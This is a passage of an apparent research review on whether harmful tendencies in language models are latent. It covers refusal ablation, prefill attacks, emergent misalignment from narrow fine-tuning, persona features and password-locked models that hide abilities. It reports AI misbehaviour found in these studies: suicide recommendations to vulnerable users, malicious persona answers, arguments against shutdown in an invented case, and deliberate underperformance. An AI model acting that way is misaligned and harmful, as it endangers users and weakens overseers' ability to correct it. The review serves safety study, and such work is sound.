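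Refusal training could plausibly have concealed the ability, because chat models commonly learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and this denial is the wrong answer after an injection. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on pairs of answers that favoured affirming such states over denying them, and correct detections again rose substantially.

However, ablation did not restore the base model's behavior. Before post-training, Gemma said "yes" about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared during a stage of post-training that teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. Post-training therefore seems to have created both the ability and the habit of denial that hid it, rather than just masking an ability the base model already had.

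A control with random directions makes it less likely that the improvement comes from a general disturbance to the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that ablating a random direction of matched magnitude gave no improvement in most settings, whereas ablating the refusal direction helped to some extent in all five models tested. Each model's best improvement, measured as hits minus false alarms, ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. These figures probably overstate the effect, because each is the best of many combinations of layer and strength, and each combination had only ten trials without an injection. At the strength used for the main Gemma result, OLMo's average gain was negligible.

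Ablation may also have created some of the improvement. Some features that helped signal an injection in the unaltered Gemma were less closely related to detection after ablation, and the researchers suggest that the ablated model may detect injections through routes the original did not use. If so, the ablated model's hit rate overstates what the original could have reported.

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.1 associated with text in which the model examines its own processing. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine 0.063), so projecting out refusal would remove only about 0.4 percent of the self-examination direction's squared length (0.063²). But the geometry alone can't establish how refusal and self-report interact, because later layers combine directions in complicated ways and ablation could still affect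 self-reports indirectly.

### More optimistic about Polish shares

If ablation only removed refusals, it should not change how a model behaves on tasks it never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with predictions about the Warsaw stock exchange. The models played a fund's research director, who reads analysts' briefings and a debate and then bets that a share will go up or down. Short-term share price movements are nearly random, so a consistent difference between two models is more likely to reflect inclination than skill.

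Fafuła compared the official versions of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with ablated versions made by a single third party. Every week for 18 weeks, each of the four models made five predictions for each of 60 shares, for a total of 21,600 predictions. All four received the same briefings and prompt, and none ever refused.

The table shows how the ablated models differed from the originals. The models also had to write a sentence admitting the case against their own decision, and the figures on length and wording describe that sentence.

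| Change after ablation | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the share will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Mean stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the admission | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of the admission | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Bets with a horizon of one week | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

So the ablated Gemma predicted a rise about 660 more times in 5,400 predictions than the original did, and the ablated Qwen about 400 more times. The 15.4 percent rise in Warsaw's main index over the period can't explain the difference, because the original and ablated models saw the same evidence. The ablated models were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell. They were no better than the originals at choosing shares.

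Fafuła gives two reasons to reject the "disinhibition" account, which holds that refusal training suppressed an optimism already in the original models and ablation released it. First, the original models completed all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so there was no refusal for ablation to remove. Second, a less inhibited model should be more confident, but stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma.

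The absence of refusals shows that refusing did not block optimistic answers, but the direction that produces refusals could still inhibit them by making a model more cautious in general. After ablation, both model families were more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt, which is roughly what we would expect if ablation removed such caution.

The opposite changes in confidence are harder to reconcile with broader inhibition, but Gemma's confidence fell by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. That fall is statistically clear but would hardly matter to anyone using the model. The share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose more substantially, from 16 to 30 percent, though Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. Even if we treat Gemma's confidence as unchanged, a general release of inhibition should have raised it, as happened in Qwen. The simplest explanation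 is that the direction is connected to other behaviour differently in the two models.

Only the increase in optimism confirmed a prediction that Fafuła had registered in advance. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because hardly any answers in any version were that unconfident. The list of uncertainty words was written after the run, so the finding based on it is exploratory. The models made all their predictions in one role, in one language, over one 18-week period. The ablated models may have become more agreeable or positive in general, and a test confined to shares can't distinguish that from financial optimism.

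Two technical errors could easily have been mistaken for effects of ablation. One was that the ablated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages into the format a model expects. The template garbled the system prompt by wrapping it in brackets and stray formatting codes, so at first the two versions of Gemma did not receive the same instructions. Fafuła discovered this by comparing the exact input each model received, discarded the ablated model's results, and reran it with the correct template.

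An earlier pilot appeared to show that ablation removed low-confidence answers, but it compared versions compressed by different methods. With uncompressed models, low-confidence answers became more common in Gemma after ablation. People who download an ablated model may therefore be testing several changes at once, and any of them could produce a behaviour that looks like a hidden tendency of the original model.

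Fafuła compared each ablated model only with its original. The experiment therefore shows that these ablated models behave differently on a task without refusals, but not that the refusal direction was responsible. Removing some other direction might have had a similar effect.

### Answers that someone else began

Random directions matter in a test of whether models recognise when someone else has written part of their answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer to a harmful request, and the model continues it. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, did this to ten open-weight models and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

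A model that recognised the interference would claim its own answers as intended and disown the others. They measured this with a recognition gap:

Δ = P(claims the answer | no prefill) − P(claims the answer | prefill)

Qwen3 14B claimed 86.8 percent of its own answers and 12.7 percent of the prefilled ones. This gap of 74.1 points was the largest of the ten models, and the smallest models had little or no gap. On average, the ten models claimed 25.3 percent of the prefilled answers.

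The researchers then ablated refusal in six of the models. The gap fell to within 6 points of zero in every one, which suggests that recognition depends on refusal. The models' explanations also suggest this. For instance, when Llama models disowned an answer, they most often cited their policies or ethical guidelines.

But ablating a random direction also closed part of the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In three of them, ablating the refusal direction had a larger effect than ablating any of the ten random directions. In Qwen3 14B, ablating a random direction narrowed the gap by about as much as ablating the refusal direction did. A tester who had ablated only the refusal direction in that model would have seen a large drop and wrongly taken it as evidence that the gap was specifically connected to refusal.

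This is surprising because a random direction normally accounts for very little of a model's activity. If r is a random direction of length one in a space of n dimensions, then on average

(r·h)² = |h|² / n

Projecting one direction out of a 5,000-dimensional space removes, on average, one five-thousandth of the activity's squared length. If so small a change can make Qwen3 14B lose recognition, that recognition must be fragile, and its loss is weak evidence about refusal.

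Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 2.1 points of the original whether Nguyen and colleagues ablated the refusal direction or a random one. A model can thus keep its general knowledge and still behave quite differently when asked about its own answers, a change that a standard test of general ability would not have detected.

The result was clearer in the larger Gemma 3 27B. Ablating random directions left its gap at about 17.6 points, close to where it started, while ablating the refusal direction reduced it to 2.4. Ablating a random direction is a fairly mild control, though, because the refusal direction probably accounts for more of the model's activity. The experiments on injected concepts had a better random control in this respect, because the researchers matched its magnitude.

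The size of the gap also doesn't show how each model's behaviour changed. In four of the six models, the gap closed mainly because the model claimed more of the prefilled answers, but in Qwen3 32B it closed mainly because the model disowned more of its own answers. Gemma 3 12B claimed fewer answers of either kind, but the researchers had not found a clean refusal direction in that model and think they removed a good deal of ordinary behaviour along with the refusals.

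Refusal ablation had apparently opposite effects on Gemma 3 27B in the two lines of research. The model became better at detecting an injected concept but worse at recognising a prefilled answer. It would therefore be wrong to say that refusal training simply hides or simply provides an ability to introspect.

The two tasks may depend on refusal in different ways. A habit of denying internal states interferes with reporting an injected concept, whereas a habit of refusing harmful requests helps a model disown a harmful answer, because the model doesn't normally give such answers. This explanation fits two Qwen models well. Their gap almost disappeared when the prefill was harmless text unrelated to the user's request, so they seem to have relied on the harmfulness of the answer. It doesn't fit the Gemma models, whose gap was at least as large with the harmless text. They must have been using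 some other cue, and it is unclear why ablating refusal should have removed it.

### A sibling that answers everything

The helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes behaved harmfully without being asked to. Wang and colleagues gave it 44 prompts on subjects such as health, money and power, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By this standard, 7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

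The misaligned answers fell into a few narrow areas. In about half of them, a user asked an innocent question about a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. Most of the others were lists of insults that the user had not asked for, or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

The 7 percent average understates how serious this is. Only 9.1 percent of the prompts came from vulnerable users, and if all the suicide recommendations were responses to those prompts, the model recommended suicide in more than a third of its conversations with these users. The average also depends on the choice of prompts, so the same model would have looked considerably more misaligned if the set had included twice as many vulnerable users.

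Wang and colleagues think this behaviour probably generalised from the helpful-only training, which the shipped GPT-4o never had. That training taught the model to comply when users asked for cruel insults, instructions for self-harm, or help with other dangerous activities, and the unrequested answers were on the same subjects. The behaviour therefore may not show what the shipped model would be like without its refusals.

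Explaining the arguments against shutdown in the invented case would require a broader effect than this kind of narrow spillover. It would have to be closer to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, flawed data leads to harmful behaviour on many subjects.

Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned the helpful-only model on harmless data written by people, such as answers to maths and programming problems. Its misalignment score rose from 7 percent to as much as three times that, and its answers remained coherent. The additional misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. Some other harmless data sets left the score about the same or lowered it, so further training did not always increase it.

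There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning amplified a tendency the helpful-only model already had. The model recommended suicide before the fine-tuning, nothing in the harmless data would explain why it did so more often afterward, and the increase occurred only in areas where it had already behaved badly. If the tendency had been too rare for the tester to notice beforehand, the same training might have seemed to create it.

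The shipped GPT-4o reacted differently to human-written data. It also gave some misaligned answers after as few as five to ten training steps, but with a lot of incoherence. One version, trained on harmless Python code, answered a question about keeping a neighbour off the lawn with a muddled suggestion about urinating on it. When the researchers excluded models that were incoherent more than about 5 percent of the time, less than 1 percent of the remaining answers were misaligned.

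Incoherence makes misalignment scores hard to interpret, because a judge may count a garbled answer as a malicious one. The content of the data seems to have mattered little, since deliberately chosen bad data, such as code with security flaws, produced only slightly more misalignment than harmless data, and not consistently. When GPT-4o minimally reworded four of the data sets, models trained on the new versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. The researchers suspect that training a model on text unlike its own caused these problems. A tester who looked only at the misalignment score could have mistaken this side effect for a hidden tendency.

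The sibling comparison is some evidence that the shipped model did not have the same tendency to recommend suicide. Similar training amplified the tendency in its sibling but brought out nothing comparable in the shipped model while its answers stayed coherent. But any safety training that survived the fine-tuning could have kept suppressing the tendency in the shipped model.

We would learn more from a copy of the helpful-only model saved just before OpenAI began rewarding it for answering everything. If that copy already recommended suicide to vulnerable users, the reward could not have created the tendency. The tendency might then have come from pretraining, which GPT-4o shares, and GPT-4o's safety training might be all that keeps it from showing. If the copy did not recommend suicide, the reward would be the more likely source, and the helpful-only model's answers would be very weak evidence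 about GPT-4o.

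## Does training on narrow harmful data activate an existing persona or build a new one?

Emergent misalignment spreads much further from the training data than the helpful-only GPT-4o's bad behaviour did. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the share of misaligned answers in that work at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

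"Emergent Misalignment" also includes a control in which the assistant writes nearly the same insecure code, but the user asks for it to use in a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced much less broad misalignment, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough to cause it. The two datasets differed in what they implied about the assistant, because it harmed an unsuspecting user only in the original.

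This is close to an ideal sham intervention, and it makes a general side effect of fine-tuning an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't show where the malice came from. The model might have adopted a malicious persona (a consistent character) that it had already learned to imitate in pretraining, or the examples might have taught it something new.

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why training on narrow harmful data changes a model's behaviour more broadly. On the inference account, the model treats the examples as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a malicious writer is five times as likely as an honest one to produce each insecure answer. Ten such answers multiply the odds of malice by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. If the user asked for the flaws as teaching material, an honest writer is about as likely to supply them, so the odds hardly change. Training does not literally calculate these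 odds, but it favours whatever makes the examples more probable, and a malicious character makes insecure answers more probable.

On the accumulation account, no such character has to exist before training. Training changes the weights in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour too.

### A toxic character in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues found evidence for the inference account with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

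h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given text. Researchers call each direction d a feature and work out what it represents by reading the texts where its coefficient is largest.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. This made it broadly misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on correct advice in the same subjects did not. An autoencoder had learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The researchers picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning and steered the model with each.

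The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other strong features represent sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

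Fine-tuning on written answers might pass on a bad attitude through their wording, particularly if a model wrote them under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with only a score for each answer, which was higher when the answer was inaccurate. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A score carries very little information about how a villain talks, so the model probably supplied that itself.

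The dictionary is biased, however, because the autoencoder learned it before the harmful fine-tuning and can only describe the change in terms of older features. If fine-tuning also built something new, this method would probably have missed it or represented it as a combination of those features.

### Looking for the persona first

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity over its words had to come from the description of the speaker.

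Nadaf collected these differences in four subject areas and found the four directions that best captured them in each. Each set of four directions spans a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activity. The subspaces from different subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and two random subspaces of this size would score about 0.0008 (4/5,120). The model therefore represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in similar ways.

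Fine-tuning this model on narrow bad advice made 27.7 percent of its answers misaligned. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the model's activity throughout the fine-tuning, none were. Projecting out a random subspace instead left 27.5 percent misaligned. Nadaf also added the persona subspace, at increasing strengths, to the activity of the model that had not been fine-tuned. Misaligned answers rose from none to 45.4 percent, while nearly all the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

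These results show that something already in the chat model before fine-tuning on bad advice can produce broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence about why narrow training spreads, because the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. Since the model never learned to give bad medical advice, the absence of broader misalignment, such as praising dictators, is unsurprising. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character. The model could still learn a harmless task under the same projection, but that task may not have needed the subspace.

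The random control was also a fairly mild intervention, as in the prefill experiments, because the persona subspace presumably carried more of the model's activity than the random one. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, since its answers became more coherent under the projection. Projecting out the persona subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by 36 percent, so the finished model may have had other ways to express it.

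These results all come from one model, and the origin of the subspace is unclear. Nadaf extracted it after post-training, so it could come from pretraining or from the stage that trained the model to be a careful assistant, since training a model to be cautious might also sharpen its representation of recklessness.

Comparing insecure with educational code also gave a different result in this smaller model than in GPT-4o, where the educational control made emergent misalignment so striking. At the first step of training, the insecure version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did, as the inference account predicts, but ordinary harmless chat pushed it harder than either. By the end, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8.0 percent) as those trained on the insecure version (1.8 to 5.2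 percent).

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) provides further evidence of shared machinery, in a still smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned the model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If every head were equally likely to rank highly, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would be about 0.001.

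Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial version, and by smaller amounts in the other two. So the three training runs changed some of the same parts, which suggests that something about the original model made those parts easy for training to change. But the original heads did not produce the misalignment, since restoring their output reduced it.

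### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

If the persona comes from pretraining, different pretraining data might weaken it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents about AI systems. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

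Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and told each model that it was an AI assistant. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of cases. The rate was 31 percent for the model trained on filtered text, 51 percent for the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and 9 percent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. They then put all four models through identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

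Pretraining data can therefore give a model a lasting tendency that post-training doesn't necessarily erase. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful advice, all of them developed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining condition consistently did better than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

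The activation account is compatible with this result. The filter targeted discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It was not designed to remove human tyrants, swindlers and poisoners, and a would-be ruler who imposes censorship resembles these characters more than a rogue computer. The documents about well-behaved AI often described the bad option before the AI rejected it, so they may even have helped the model represent misbehaviour. A decisive test would remove villains of every kind from the pretraining data, but the resulting model would be very unlike ordinary language models.

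### Villainous text and a villainous assistant

If fine-tuning activates a villain persona learned in pretraining, training on more text about villains might have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first repeated the search for persona features in four models and tested 126 candidates by steering. Of these, 25 made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment.

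They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features. Many were about fictional villains, domination or coercive control, and others had little in common except a mocking tone. The models' pretraining data are not public, so these documents show what kind of text the features respond to, but not necessarily where the models learned those features.

For three of the features, the researchers turned the documents into training examples by having one model write a user request for each document and another clean up the text while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these examples produced misaligned answers at most 4.58 percent of the time, and in that case 32 percent of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, Gemma 3 trained on them gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent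 of the time, with under 10 percent incoherent. Synthetic examples inspired by random documents led to misaligned answers only 4.0 percent of the time at the same training settings, so the villainous content contributed.

In a separate check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the raw documents. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models' outputs often resembled web pages and did not show reliable, coherent misalignment. Making a persona feature more active is therefore not enough to make the assistant adopt the persona. Vetter and colleagues suggest that successful fine-tuning binds a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. An example of an assistant giving a user malicious advice forms that bond directly, which a story that only describes a villain does not.

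The mismatch in format could also explain the failure, since a model that can barely answer a question has little chance to answer it maliciously. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from training on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most popular and the least popular answers caused broad misalignment, and the least popular caused more. Since even the popular answers caused it, some of the misalignment probably came from training on human text in general, as with the human-written data that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o. Only the difference between the two sets is good evidence that bad content mattered.

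### Is it a coherent villain?

The word "persona" suggests that the fine-tuned model has become a particular character. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality ten times as each person, on a scale from 0 to 5.

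GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73 percent after. The same character also gave less consistent answers. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as one divided by the average spread of repeated answers, and it fell by 75 percent on average across four models, which means the spread became four times as large.

Much of this also happened after training on secure code. GPT-4o's extreme ratings rose to 48 percent, and consistency across the four models fell by 60 percent, meaning the spread was two and a half times as large. A tester without that control would have attributed the whole change to the harmful content. The remaining difference is substantial. When the secure-code models' ratings varied, they usually differed by one point on the scale, while the insecure-code models' ratings more often differed by two or more.

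Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied in one model, Qwen3-235B. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each independent direction, their measure is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio (PR) is 4 when four directions have 4 units of variation each, but only about 1.5 when one direction has 13 units and the other three have 1 each. In the final layer, the PR was 10.5 percent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, so this is modest evidence of collapse into fewer directions.

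Moving every character an equal distance towards villainy would leave the PR unchanged, so a simple shift can't explain the result. The questionnaire answers were also a poor match for a villain's. The original models rated care and fairness as unimportant when they played an openly toxic character, but most models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything as important, including care and fairness. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could shift towards a dark character and become worse at maintaining all of its characters at the same time.

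Another rival to the persona account comes from training on wrong but harmless answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect solutions to maths problems. After training on solutions with small mistakes, 4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60 percent after training on the most absurd solutions. They found the same trend in trivia, cooking and sport. The model became more misaligned the less it believed the answers it was trained to give.

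They suggest that the cause is inconsistency between what the model asserts and what it still represents as true. To test this, they taught the model false versions of recent events using two sets of examples. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Measuring eight persona traits in the training data did not distinguish the two sets.

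The inference account can explain part of this. Someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is a liar, so the examples are evidence of a dishonest character. Training on the wrong answers raised dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism the most. But if a dark persona caused all the damage, some measure of personas should predict which training will do more of it, and these eight traits did not.

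### Thirty-six answers to a questionnaire

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on data that explicitly described a bad character. They took 36 statements from two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure Machiavellianism, a tendency towards cynical manipulation, and trained the models to answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever was more Machiavellian. They adjusted the statements so that each answer was right half the time, so a model could not succeed simply by agreeing.

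The models' average score for Machiavellianism on a separate questionnaire rose from 2.73 to 4.22 out of 5. This shows only a little generalization, because both questionnaires measure the same trait. In moral dilemmas where the harmful act is wrong under both of the main ethical theories the researchers considered, the models endorsed the harm 54.0 percent of the time, up from 22.3 percent. In a game with three opportunities to gain by deceiving another player, they lied an average of 1.43 times, up from 1.03.

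Thirty-six replies about manipulation do not contain instructions for each dilemma, so the models must have filled in a good deal from what they already knew. Another result suggests that they drew on an existing character. Lulla and colleagues trained other copies on questionnaires for narcissism and psychopathy, and these copies also scored highest on Machiavellianism, even above the trait they were trained on. But the original models already scored slightly higher on Machiavellianism than on the other two traits, which may explain some of the pattern.

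They also trained copies on the same statements with the opposite answers, and those copies scored lower than the original models on all three traits. Training could evidently give the models a kinder character as easily as a crueller one. It would be arbitrary to say that only the first training revealed what the models were really like.

### Knowing the part and playing it

Representing a villain is different from being disposed to act as one. A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without being inclined to poison anyone. A language model needs some representation of malice to summarise *Othello*, recognise a scam or predict the next line of an abusive message. We should therefore expect to find that representation in a released model, whether or not the model is well-behaved.

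The steering experiments do not close this gap, because Gemma's steered refusal to discuss yoga and Nadaf's 45.4 percent both show what happens when an experimenter intervenes. Without steering, the original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true rate was probably below 0.75 percent, but they came from only eight questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

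GPT-4o's toxic persona feature can become more active without the model behaving badly. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature became more active once 5 percent of the examples were bad, but the model's misalignment score was still zero. Clear misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code, so the feature was a useful early warning.

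On Lewis's account of dispositions, the original model has a latent tendency only if it already contains the complete basis for that tendency. A representation of a villain is only part of that basis. There must also be a connection that makes the assistant act as the villain without being asked, and the harmful examples seem to supply it. Refusal training could have been hiding an existing connection, but results from GPT-4o give little support for this. The helpful-only version showed no general misalignment before training on bad advice, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version.

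The speed of the change is also weak evidence that the original model had a hidden villainous persona, because the change reverses just as quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. By the reasoning that infers a hidden villain from the first change, this reversal would show that the misaligned model was a good assistant underneath.

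Defenders of the activation account can argue persuasively that when a little training changes a model's behavior so broadly, this reveals something about the original model. The 6,000 coding answers used in training never mention dictators. On this account, the model connects the two because its weights already associate careless code, cruel advice and contempt for people with the same sort of character. If a model kept these things separate, the same examples would have taught it only to write bad code. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The original model therefore helps determine where the misalignment appears, although different training data also produced different patterns.

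In practice, a developer could activate the harmful persona by accident, for example by using a health data set in which a quarter of the examples are wrong, or a badly designed scoring system that rewards bad answers. Someone could also activate it on purpose with data that look harmless, such as wrong maths solutions, which would get past a filter that screens for dangerous content.

This reply shows only that the model was disposed to acquire a tendency to misbehave, which is a weaker claim than that it already had a latent one. The pretraining experiments are the best evidence that the two are distinct. The models that Tice and colleagues trained differed widely in how often they chose misaligned actions before the harmful fine-tuning, but none of the pretraining conditions made them reliably more resistant to becoming misaligned. If emergent misalignment reflected how misaligned a model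 already was, the model that misbehaved least beforehand should have resisted the fine-tuning best.

The same experiments also give an example of an existing connection between the assistant and a misaligned character. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in about a third of the scenarios even after post-training, and the researchers found this by prompting it, without changing its weights. Prompting may be less likely to reveal such a connection in larger models with more thorough safety training. GPT-5.2, for example, chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time.

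In the invented case, the 500 compliant answers may have implied an assistant that ignores its developer's rules, and the model could have already known from fiction how such a machine talks about being switched off. Fine-tuning would then have made the assistant play a character the model already knew. The 60 conversations would show that the shipped model was easy to push into that role, but not that it was already playing it when it shipped. That ease should still worry a developer who lets customers fine-tune the model.

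## How much does the training have to supply?

A French speaker needs only a short request to switch to French, while someone who doesn't speak the language needs years of lessons. Several groups of researchers have looked for the same contrast in language models. If a model can do something complicated after very little training, it probably already had most of what it needed, but if it needs a great deal of training, the training probably supplied what was missing. By this reasoning, harmful tendencies that appear after a short round of fine-tuning look latent, but that conclusion depends on whether the reasoning holds for tendencies as well as for skills.

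### Abilities hidden behind a password

One way to test the idea is to hide an ability on purpose and see how much training restores it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

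On tasks that call for a long written answer, such as programming and competition maths, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution gives the model more information than the letter of the right option does. A choice among four options carries at most two bits. The researchers had hidden all of these abilities themselves, so they knew the abilities were present, yet the number of examples needed varied by a factor of hundreds.

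Training on one subject also often restored performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password. So a behaviour that appears on a subject the fine-tuning didn't cover, as in the invented shutdown case, could be latent. But emergent misalignment spreads to other subjects just as readily, so the spread doesn't show whether the tendency is old or new.

In one check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's poor answers. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers are very unlikely to have taught the models to do better, so simply changing the weights may have partly unlocked them.

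A model that learns an ability first and a lock afterwards may be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which is still not much. The researchers had deliberately trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, so abilities that go unused for other reasons might be harder to recover. They also note that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it is not clear whether it brings out hidden abilities or trains them back in.

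There is also evidence that teaching a model a new skill takes much more training than eliciting one it already has. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that never learned to correct errors because its pretraining included only maths solutions without mistakes. Fine-tuning all of its weights taught it this skill only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining.

Most practical cases involve more training than one demonstration but less than a second pretraining. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour the base model already has, but accepts that it can also teach new skills. It says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

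### Counting parameters and bits

Examples vary too much to be a good unit of measurement, so researchers can instead limit how much of the model the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Such models typically have billions of weights, so even tens of thousands is a tiny fraction.

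In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further by training just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. With that training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Twenty-six bytes can hold only 26 characters of plain text, which is too little for a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the original weights.

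The count also depends on the method. Morris and colleagues needed reinforcement learning to train so few numbers, and supervised fine-tuning required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A large update may therefore reflect an inefficient method rather than how much the model had to learn.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the different methods on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights:

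C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program P such that P, using θ, scores at least δ on T

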